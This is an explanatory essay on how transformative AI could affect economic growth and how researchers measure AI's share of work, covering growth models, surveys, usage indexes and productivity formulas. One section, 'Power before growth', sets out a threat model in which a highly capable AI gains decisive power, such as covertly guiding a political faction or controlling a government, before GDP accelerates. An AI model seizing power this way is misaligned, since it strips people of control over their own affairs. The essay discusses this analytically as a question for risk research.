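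Today, capital cannot sustain growth for long without people. A farmer's second tractor adds less output than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing unless someone can drive it. Rich economies have kept growing because new technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive each year.

Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. This definition describes how growth would happen and sets no threshold. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and total output is

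Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose each machine builds half a machine a year, owners reinvest 40 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 percent a year. This growth continues without new inventions because new machines no longer require additional workers. If engineers double A, the annual output of each machine, growth rises to 35 percent, and it keeps rising as long as they keep improving A.

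Land and minerals could still limit growth, since machines cannot make more of them. If each unit of output needed a fixed amount of a resource that nothing could replace, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

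They therefore consider a softer limit, in which land earns a steady 5 percent of income and automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. To convert TFP growth to output growth, we now divide by 0.05 instead of 0.67. If invention continues to raise TFP by 1 percent a year, annual output growth rises from 1.5 percent to 20 percent.

Automating research has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek find that it would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. One reason, from work by Ben Jones that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, is that even with unlimited AI intelligence, innovation would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to adopt the results. An AI that does brilliant research but cannot build or run a factory might therefore raise growth much less than one that is worse at research but can do both.

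### How quickly machines could make more machines

Trammell and Korinek's model doesn't specify how large A is in practice. A 2026 calculation estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy iron ore, coal and electricity, and machine makers buy steel. The calculation covers 398 industries and adds data on how much equipment each needs and how fast the equipment wears out. The result is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

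The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work but no other technology improves. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, and one server with eight AI chips can replace over a hundred workers. Mining needs twice as much capital as today because ores get worse and fossil fuels have to be replaced. Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings tie up capital for an average of six months before they are ready.

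| Use of output | Factories at emergency capacity | Factories running all week without a break |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | doubles in 1.2 years | doubles in 9 months |
| Part consumed | doubles in 2.2 years | doubles in 1.2 years |

The doubling time for an economy run by robots would probably fall between the two columns, since robots don't need shifts but machines still need maintenance. The slowest of the four results corresponds to growth of about 37 percent a year, still above Davidson's 30 percent. Robots and computing power could also cost much more than the central case assumes. If both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at today's rate of factory use, not counting mining and construction delays.

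These growth rates apply to an economy already reorganised around making machines. The United States today produces too many services and consumer goods, and too little metal and machinery, to grow this fast. The shift would take several years, and advanced chip production might be slow to expand during that time.

Someone also has to want the output. If people remain in control and mostly want houses, meals and holidays, they would probably have little reason to double the number of steelworks every year. Rival firms or countries might do so to avoid falling behind, since a country that reinvested all its output would soon have a much larger economy than one that reinvested half. But input-output tables cannot support that prediction, because it is about politics.

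The calculation depends most on the assumption of full automation. Labour would again limit growth wherever people were still needed, but under full automation the calculation suggests that neither ore nor construction delays would keep growth near 3 percent. If that is right, a forecast of slow growth implies that full automation will not happen or that people will choose not to use it for growth.

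### Experts who grant the capability but not the growth

Karger and colleagues tested how forecasters handle this question by asking them to assume that AI becomes extremely capable. They ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent an average of eight hours on it.

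The study describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days. No freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it. It can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, negotiate the film contract and manage the publishing company with the skill of a highly competent chief executive. Robots can make a hot drink, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people. They can also do the full range of tasks in advanced factories, including those that need the most dexterity.

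Such abilities count only if AI is about as reliable as professionals and costs no more to run than a professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time. The scenario describes only what AI systems are able to do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could still delay their use.

Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. Respondents then forecast the US economy under their own expectations about AI and under each of the three scenarios. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050 under its own expectations and in the rapid scenario. GDP growth is averaged over the preceding five years. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have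 a job or are looking for one. It was about 62 percent at the start of 2026.

| Group | GDP growth, own expectations | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Participation, own expectations | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

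When asked to imagine AI that can run companies and robots that can fix plumbing, the median economist expects the economy to grow 3.5 percent a year, doubling every 20 years instead of every 28. That is slower than the average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973. Even the AI experts' median is less than a fifth of the 30 percent threshold. The economists' forecast for TFP growth, 2.5 percent a year by 2050, comes closer to a threshold. It is about two and a half times the recent average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues require at least three times that average.

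The forecasts for labor force participation are more dramatic. Economists expect the US rate to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with about 3 points in the slow one. The rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scenarios to AI and estimate it at roughly 10 million jobs, though they caution that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

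These median forecasts are very uncertain. The median economist's 80 percent range in the rapid scenario runs from 1 to 7 percent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. At 45.5 percent participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Economists most often explained their low growth forecasts by the slow spread of new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and the time needed to build power stations and data centres. Some thought unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce growth in the rapid scenario. Respondents who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs. A few doubted that US GDP would remain meaningful, because nobody knows whether it would include production in outer space or whether the United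 States would still exist.

Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group they classed as well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent lowered the rapid forecast for 2050 from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards it.

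Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in the economists' forecasts for 2050 growth into parts. About 80 percent is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast rather than disagreement between economists. About 19 percent comes from economists expecting different growth from the same level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from different views about which level AI will reach. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for about 40 percent and 0.2 percent of the variance.

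The economists disagree about AI progress, however. A quarter of them put the chance of the slow scenario at 17 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect capability to have little effect on growth. Their median growth forecast for the years up to 2030 is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Disagreement about capability would matter far more among people who expect rapid AI progress to bring growth of 30 percent. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not capture the most extreme views in the AI industry, and they capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts. Their result therefore shows what economists disagree about, but it does not refute Cunningham's account of the wider debate.

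The gap between 3.5 percent and the input-output result of 37 percent or more is very large, given how similar the assumed technology is. It exists partly because the rapid scenario stops short of full automation. It may also exist partly because some respondents did not accept the scenario as written. Those whose explanations departed from it most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, and the input-output result depends on robots.

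Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, when these abilities exist in the scenario. It is a weaker reason for 2050, because firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that cost no more than people, and AI would presumably have improved further. Anyone who accepts the whole scenario, including the robots, and still forecasts 3.5 percent growth has to assume some other obstacle that lasts for decades, such as regulation or tasks that only people can do.

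### Power before growth

Kokotajlo objects to using GDP as the measure because AI could gain decisive power before growth accelerates. For people trying to reduce the risks from AI, the date that matters is the point of no return, Kokotajlo's term for when they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, and either could come first.

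AI might gain power before it accelerates economic growth, partly because of cost. AI probably has to do many ordinary jobs more cheaply than people to accelerate the world economy, but a single very intelligent system might be enough to guide a political faction from behind the scenes, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Taking power could also be quicker than building factories and competing with established firms. Cortés, for example, needed only two years to conquer Mexico. Rival states might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it affected the balance of power but not GDP.

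Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the same path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. An observer who waited for GDP growth to accelerate before concluding that Europe was becoming dominant would have been at least 150 years late. Kokotajlo doesn't rely heavily on the analogy, and accepts that growth might accelerate before the point of no return or at the same time.

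The best reply is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to seize power, so we should expect growth to accelerate at least somewhat first. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate about 30 percent of human tasks to speed up world growth noticeably, and that by then it could probably do enough to take power as well. But as AI approached 30 percent of all tasks, company accounts and workplace surveys would clearly show it, even if GDP had barely changed. GDP is therefore a late indicator, which is a reason to watch earlier ones as well. William Nordhaus did this when he proposed tests for an approaching acceleration. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than GDP. None of these measures would help if the decisive system were secret or too expensive for ordinary use.

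If AI controlled a government while the economy grew at 3 percent, it would be dominant in the sense of control but would not meet any growth threshold. Cotra's definition covers some such cases because it is based on the growth that would occur if people used AI wherever that was profitable. AI that a state kept to itself would count as transformative if its general use would have made the world economy grow ten times as fast. GDP statistics could not show this, however, because the growth would not have happened.

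## Measuring the share of tasks that AI performs

The effects of AI would appear late in GDP, so economists also try to measure directly how much of the economy's work AI does. They start from a list of tasks, assign each one a weight, and then look for evidence of which tasks AI can do or already does. Their choices at each stage greatly affect the result.

### Listing and weighting tasks

Most studies of American work use O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes each occupation by its tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. The simplest measure is the percentage of these tasks that AI does, but it ignores how much of a job each task makes up.

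*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights each task by how often people do it. O\*NET includes survey answers from workers in each occupation on whether and how often they do each task. Bouquet and Sheffi convert each answer into a number of times per year, such as 260 for a daily task and 2,080 for one done at least hourly, then divide by the total for all tasks in the occupation. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so weighting them equally would give any three about 16 percent of the job. With the frequency weights, the three most frequent tasks account for about 31 percent on average.

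The share also depends on whether we then add up workers or pay. Bouquet and Sheffi applied their weights to tasks that software built on large language models could speed up considerably. These tasks make up about 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of the wage bill, because they are more common in well-paid jobs. By these figures, this work pays about one and a half times as much per worker as other work. If AI did all of it and nothing else, it would do a majority of the economy's work measured by pay but not by employment.

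Weighting tasks by pay is also flawed because employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, so an hour that a lawyer spends on filing counts at a lawyer's rate. If AI mainly takes over the clerical parts of well-paid jobs, its share of the wage bill will overstate what firms would pay for that work separately.

Frequency is also an imperfect guide to the time spent on a task. O\*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time. This hypothetical analyst's job shows how much the assumption can matter.

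| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Share by frequency | Share by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering queries | 2,080 | 0.5 | 88% | 58% |
| Checking figures | 260 | 1 | 11% | 15% |
| Writing a report | 24 | 20 | 1% | 27% |

If AI wrote all the reports, it would do 1 percent of the job with tasks weighted by frequency and 27 percent with tasks weighted by time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their weights may understate rare tasks that take a long time.

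### Rating what AI could do

The first widely used evidence on AI and tasks was a set of predictions. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and co-authors rated O\*NET tasks by whether a language model with the abilities of GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) summarises their conclusion as language models could one day automate around half of all tasks. That overstates the ratings, since a person whose productivity has doubled is still doing the task. The cut-off is also abrupt, because a task counts in full if AI halves the time it takes but not at all if AI saves 45 percent of the time.

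Such ratings were only a rough guide to where people would use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of ratings with a survey of American workers. Depending on the set, the ratings explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks.

Clerical jobs in particular tend to have high ratings and low use. Only about 8 percent of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and modest technical skills may keep clerical workers from using AI more. People with a lot of freedom over how they work tend to use AI more than the ratings predict.

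Bick and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. That cost varies by task and by person, so even perfect ratings of the gain would not predict use. Ratings from 2023 also leave out abilities that models have gained since, so they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability.

### Matching conversations to tasks

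AI companies have records of what people ask their systems to do. For the first Anthropic Economic Index, Handa and colleagues analysed about a million conversations with Claude from December 2024 and January 2025. They used a language model to arrange the O\*NET tasks in a tree, from broad headings down to single tasks. The model then assigned each conversation to a task by working down the branches. They counted a task as one that people use AI for if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

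By this standard, 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 percent had it in at least three quarters. For physical therapists, the share was exactly a quarter. Those tasks included research and patient education but no hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation.

These figures measure how widely AI use has spread across the list of tasks, not how much of the work AI does. Fifteen conversations in a million are enough for a task to count, even if people do it millions of times a day without AI.

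It is also hard to tell who is asking and why. A question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet, and the records don't show what anyone did with the answer. The sample left out business customers, whose software can send Claude large amounts of work automatically, so it probably understates how common automation is. Korinek and colleagues cite later data from the index in which about half of use on the Claude website looks like automation, compared with about three quarters of use through the interface for other companies' software.

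Bick and colleagues identify a deeper problem with matching conversations to O\*NET tasks. A task usually combines an activity with the purpose it serves in some occupation, while a conversation often shows only the activity. Over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as drafting a contract or writing up research. Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4.

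Outsiders can't rerun the companies' analyses because the conversations are private. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, applied a similar method to a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They found AI use for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations, compared with 4 percent in Anthropic's analysis. Many of their conversations were with older models, and they had to lower the cut-off because they had fewer conversations. The result suggests that the 4 percent figure depends a good deal on the sample and the cut-off.

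Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used Anthropic's data to create a newer score, observed exposure, which Korinek and colleagues adopt. An occupation's score is the share of its working time spent on tasks with significant work-related use of Claude. Where Claude only assists a person, the use counts at half weight. The average score is 22 percent in cognitive occupations, 1 percent in all others and 14 percent overall. The score improves on a plain count because it accounts for time. But it includes all the time an occupation spends on a task, even the time of people who do it without AI.

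### Asking workers

Bick and colleagues use a survey, so they don't have to guess workers' occupations. Each round covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Workers type in their job title, see the ten most important O\*NET tasks for that occupation, and tick the ones they do. Those who use generative AI at work then tick the tasks for which they regularly use it.

In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but across four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and the rate for driving trucks was zero. Some occupations had higher rates than any task, such as 79 percent for software developers, because a worker who uses AI even once counts as a user.

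Bick and colleagues also publish the distribution of these rates in ten-point bands. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 20 percent, so in roughly one in five cases where a worker does a task, that worker regularly uses AI for it.

This measure could overstate or understate AI's share of the work. It counts a consultant who drafts one report in five with AI the same as one who drafts every report that way. But workers may not notice the AI inside other software, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on use. A survey of workers can also miss full automation, because people stop reporting a task once AI has completely taken it over.

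In the survey, people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues think that learning to use AI may take some initial effort, after which workers can easily try it on other tasks. If so, AI's share of the work could keep rising for some time even without better models. Average hours of AI use per user at work, however, have stayed flat since late 2024, but hours are becoming a poor measure because an agent can keep working while its user does something else.

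### Testing AI on real work

Records of use don't show whether AI does the work well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested this by comparing AI's work with that of experienced professionals. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

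For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with the AI's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. Later models matched the experts, according to Epoch AI.

The grading is somewhat subjective. Two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time, and some graders may have recognised a model by its style. Claude did especially well on appearance and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An employer might value one of these sets of strengths much more than the other.

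The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark from 2025, gave a very different result. To build it, Mantas Mazeika and co-authors collected complex projects from freelancers. They found that AI agents could automate less than 3 percent of them, as Somerstep and colleagues report. Both scores are for 2025 models and understate what AI can do now, but they show how much the results of two tests of real work can differ.

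Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. In GDPval, each request contains everything needed, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less of this context. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people.

The measured share also depends on the size of the unit. Suppose a project consists of five pieces of work, and AI has an independent 50 percent chance of doing each one acceptably. It would score 50 percent on a test of single pieces but only about 3 percent on a test of whole projects, because a project succeeds only if all five pieces are acceptable.

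Somerstep and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested the model Kimi K2.5 on simulated office work in nine occupations. The model made about 60 percent of the necessary calls to software tools correctly but scored highly on every criterion in only a small share of cases.

Even a perfect test of ability would not measure AI's share of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and redoing whatever it gets wrong. But if the model does half of its assignments as well as an expert, it saves less than half of the expert's time, because the expert has to check all of its work to find out which half is good.

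### AI's share of task instances in mid-2026

Korinek and colleagues combine evidence on tasks and use into a single figure:

performed share = affected share × diffusion share.

The affected share is the fraction of the economy's labour tasks, weighted by pay, that AI affects. The diffusion share is the fraction of the instances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set the affected share at 0.14 and the diffusion share at 0.10. Multiplying them gives 0.014, so AI performs about 1.4 percent of all task instances, including augmentation, where AI helps a person do the task. If half of the use is automation, as on the Claude website, AI does about 0.7 percent of task instances outright.

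The 0.14 is the average observed exposure score, and it is probably too low. The score counts assistance at half weight, but the formula counts it in full. If all the use were assistance, counting it in full would double the figure to 0.28. The score also counts lightly used tasks as unused, and the data are from late 2025. They come from one company, whose customers may not be typical.

Weighting the two groups of occupations by employment, rather than by pay as the formula requires, probably lowers the 0.14 figure further. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers. If they received 75 percent of all pay, for example, the average would be about 0.17.

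The 0.10 is largely a judgement. Korinek and colleagues start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI in late 2025. They choose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for few tasks and only some of the time. The affected share already partly accounts for the first reason, since it leaves out tasks for which people hardly use AI.

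The table shows the performed share for different values of the two numbers. A diffusion share of 0.32 is surely too high, because it would mean that firms with AI use it every time they do an affected task.

| Affected share | Diffusion share 0.10 | Diffusion share 0.20 | Diffusion share 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.28 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

The survey by Bick and colleagues allows a rough check. If workers regularly use AI in 20 percent of cases, and in those cases use it for a third of the instances, the performed share is about 7 percent. For the share to be 1.4 percent, they would have to use AI for only 7 percent of those instances, which seems low for something they describe as regular use. Weighting by pay would probably raise the survey figure, because it counts every worker equally and AI use is most common in professional jobs.

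AI's share of the work in mid-2026 was therefore more likely a few percent than 1.4 percent, and far from a majority by any of these estimates. But the estimates differ by a factor of five or more, so if one study found 1.4 percent this year and another found 4 percent next year, the increase could come entirely from the change of method.

The formula also treats every instance as done either with AI or without it. If AI handled 30 percent of the work in every inspection at a factory, the performed share for inspections would be 100 percent. Li and colleagues argue that firms will often find it cheapest to automate only part of a task, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For tasks that involve interpreting images, they estimated that firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11 percent of the labour cost, mostly through partial automation. Korinek and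 colleagues account for partial automation by estimating the productivity gain per instance separately, so their performed share does not measure how much labour AI saves.

### How the choice of denominator changes the answer

The same difficulties arise even within a single company that can observe its own AI closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on research tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46 percent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

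Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs. They succeeded only 25 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

The 46 percent is a success rate, and AI's share of OpenAI's research could be much lower or higher. The rate leaves out tasks that researchers kept for themselves and all shorter and longer tasks. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks of two to four hours and hand 40 of them to agents, which complete 18. The success rate is 45 percent, but AI has done 18 percent of the tasks. If the researchers then hand over another 40 harder tasks and the agents complete 10 of them, the success rate falls to 35 percent while AI's share rises to 28 percent.

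A change in the mix of work can also change the average. If monitoring and inference code were the only two kinds of work, an average of 46 percent would mean that monitoring made up 39 percent of the tasks. If that share rose to 70 percent, the average would rise to 63 percent without any improvement in the agents.

In September OpenAI had used a different comparison, reporting that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If we add those days together, AI does more than 75 percent of the research. But agents may spend many of their days on experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. As with the code at Anthropic, such work raises AI's share of the total without replacing any human work.

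Measuring by cost would give yet another share. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. If a researcher also cost the company $2,400 a day, the median level of AI use would make up half of the combined cost. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own AI, so its actual spending was probably lower.

### Chains of steps

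All of these measures treat tasks as separate items that AI takes over one at a time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that this is a mistake because work happens in sequences. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. With good enough AI, the data scientist can ask it for a draft report, and it will fetch and analyse the data along the way. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. A person checks only the final product, so checking takes about the same effort however many steps AI has done.

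Suppose that a person needs 30 minutes for each of three consecutive steps, and that checking AI's work takes 25 minutes whether it has done one step or all three. If the check reveals a mistake, AI starts over and the person checks again. Using AI for one step saves time only if it succeeds more than about 83 percent of the time. Using it for all three saves time if it succeeds at each step more than about 65 percent of the time. If the success rate is 75 percent, anyone who assesses the steps separately will predict that nobody uses AI, but the fastest choice is to use it for all three.

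AI's share of the work might therefore grow in jumps. Models could improve for years with little effect on that share, until it becomes worthwhile to hand over a whole sequence of tasks. A smooth curve fitted to past measurements would not predict such a jump.

Step-by-step ratings can also overestimate how much AI will be used. A lecturer's preparation consists of research, examples and slides, which AI can do in one block. A tutor does similar things in short bursts between exchanges with a student, so handing them to AI saves less. The two jobs could have the same share of steps suited to AI but use it in very different amounts.

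To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined Anthropic's usage data with the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, and had a language model arrange each occupation's tasks into a sequence of steps. They found that the steps people do with AI tend to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps are more scattered use AI for fewer of them. When similar steps appear in different occupations, people are more likely to use AI for them where they also use it for the neighbouring steps. These results support the theory, but the order of the steps is only a language model's estimate, and the usage data have the matching problems that Bick and colleagues describe.

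Chains also make counting harder. If AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report in response to one request, it has done three steps, but the method of Handa and colleagues would normally record one conversation about one task.

### New tasks

New kinds of work also change the total, as tutoring did in the town with five tasks, but O\*NET does not include them until someone adds them to the list. Korinek and colleagues account for new work with a ratio of new tasks for people to tasks that machines take over. They cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but that about one new task appeared for every two that machines took over from 1987 to 2017.

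This ratio determines how many of today's tasks AI would have to automate to do half of all work. Suppose that all tasks have equal weight and people do all the new ones. If no new tasks appear, AI needs to automate half of today's tasks. At the more recent ratio of one new task for every two automated, it needs to automate two thirds of them. At the earlier ratio of one for one, it needs to automate all of them.

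## How a share of tasks turns into a share of output and income

AI's share of the work can differ widely from its share of income, because income depends on price as well as quantity. If AI does half of an economy's tasks at a hundredth of the old cost, buyers will probably not keep spending half their money on those tasks. They may buy more of the cheap work or spend the savings on work that people still do. AI's share of income depends largely on how buyers divide their money between AI's work and people's work.

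### Elasticity of substitution and weak links

The elasticity of substitution measures how much buyers shift toward a task when its relative price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the relative price leads them to order about 0.5 percent more of the task relative to other tasks. At an elasticity of 1, the extra orders exactly offset the lower price, so the task keeps its share of spending. As a task gets cheaper, its share shrinks if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

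In the town with five tasks, people used to earn $7,000 a week for bookkeeping, customer service and letters, and $18,000 for nursing and roofing. Suppose AI does the first three tasks at a tenth of the old price and spending on nursing and roofing stays the same.

| Elasticity | Amount of AI's work bought, compared with before | Weekly spending on AI's work | AI's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
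| 0 | the same | $700 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $2,200 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 times | $7,000 | 28% |
| 2 | 100 times | $70,000 | 80% |

The same AI, doing the same three tasks at the same price, can therefore receive between 4 and 80 percent of the town's spending.

Economists who model AI mostly assume an elasticity below 1 for the economy as a whole, because tasks tend to depend on each other. A hospital with unlimited free record-keeping still needs nurses. A weak link is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits output however cheap the others become. The idea draws heavily on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an example from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors.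 A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive.

Weak links also affect pay in individual jobs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training more radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI could take over their whole job.

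Little evidence supports any particular elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate covering only three broad occupational groups, and they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones uses 0.3 in separate work with Christopher Tonetti.

### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, either labour or capital can perform each task instance, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. AI counts as capital under automation and as an aid to labour under augmentation. In both cases it lowers the cost of the instance, and the effect on the whole economy is roughly

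TFP gain = labour share × affected share × diffusion share × cost saving.

Researchers estimate the affected and diffusion shares from usage records and surveys. The model includes the labour share because the affected share is a fraction of pay, which is only about 60 percent of income. The cost saving is in natural logarithms, so a saving of 0.45 means the cost falls by about 36 percent.

The middle scenario for 2030 works as follows. AI affects 30 percent of the economy's labour tasks, and people or firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, with a cost saving of 0.45 on each. The gain is then

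0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The exact solution of the model is 2.9 percent.

The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total factor productivity in proportion to that activity's share of spending. The gain is the same whether AI automates the work or augments a worker, as long as the cost saving is the same. But automation affects who receives the gain, because it moves the pay for a task from workers to owners of capital.

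Hulten's theorem is less reliable for large changes because its formula holds each task's share of spending fixed, while with an elasticity below 1 that share shrinks as the task gets cheaper. If AI worked for free, the cost saving in logarithms would be infinite, and so would the gain according to the formula. In the full model, the gain would be finite as long as people had to do some of the work.

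### One formula and a tenfold disagreement

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a formula of this kind in 2024 to predict that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

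| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel use a higher value for every input. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies them, so the differences compound.

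The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from task ratings by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study that rated the abilities workers need instead of the tasks they do. That study doesn't give a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share would be similar. This is a weak point in their estimate, because shares of tasks, workers and dollars often differ widely.

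Their objection to Acemoglu's second input is more convincing. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, the automated interpretation of images, and reflects costs at the time of the study. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel calculate that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent if computing costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

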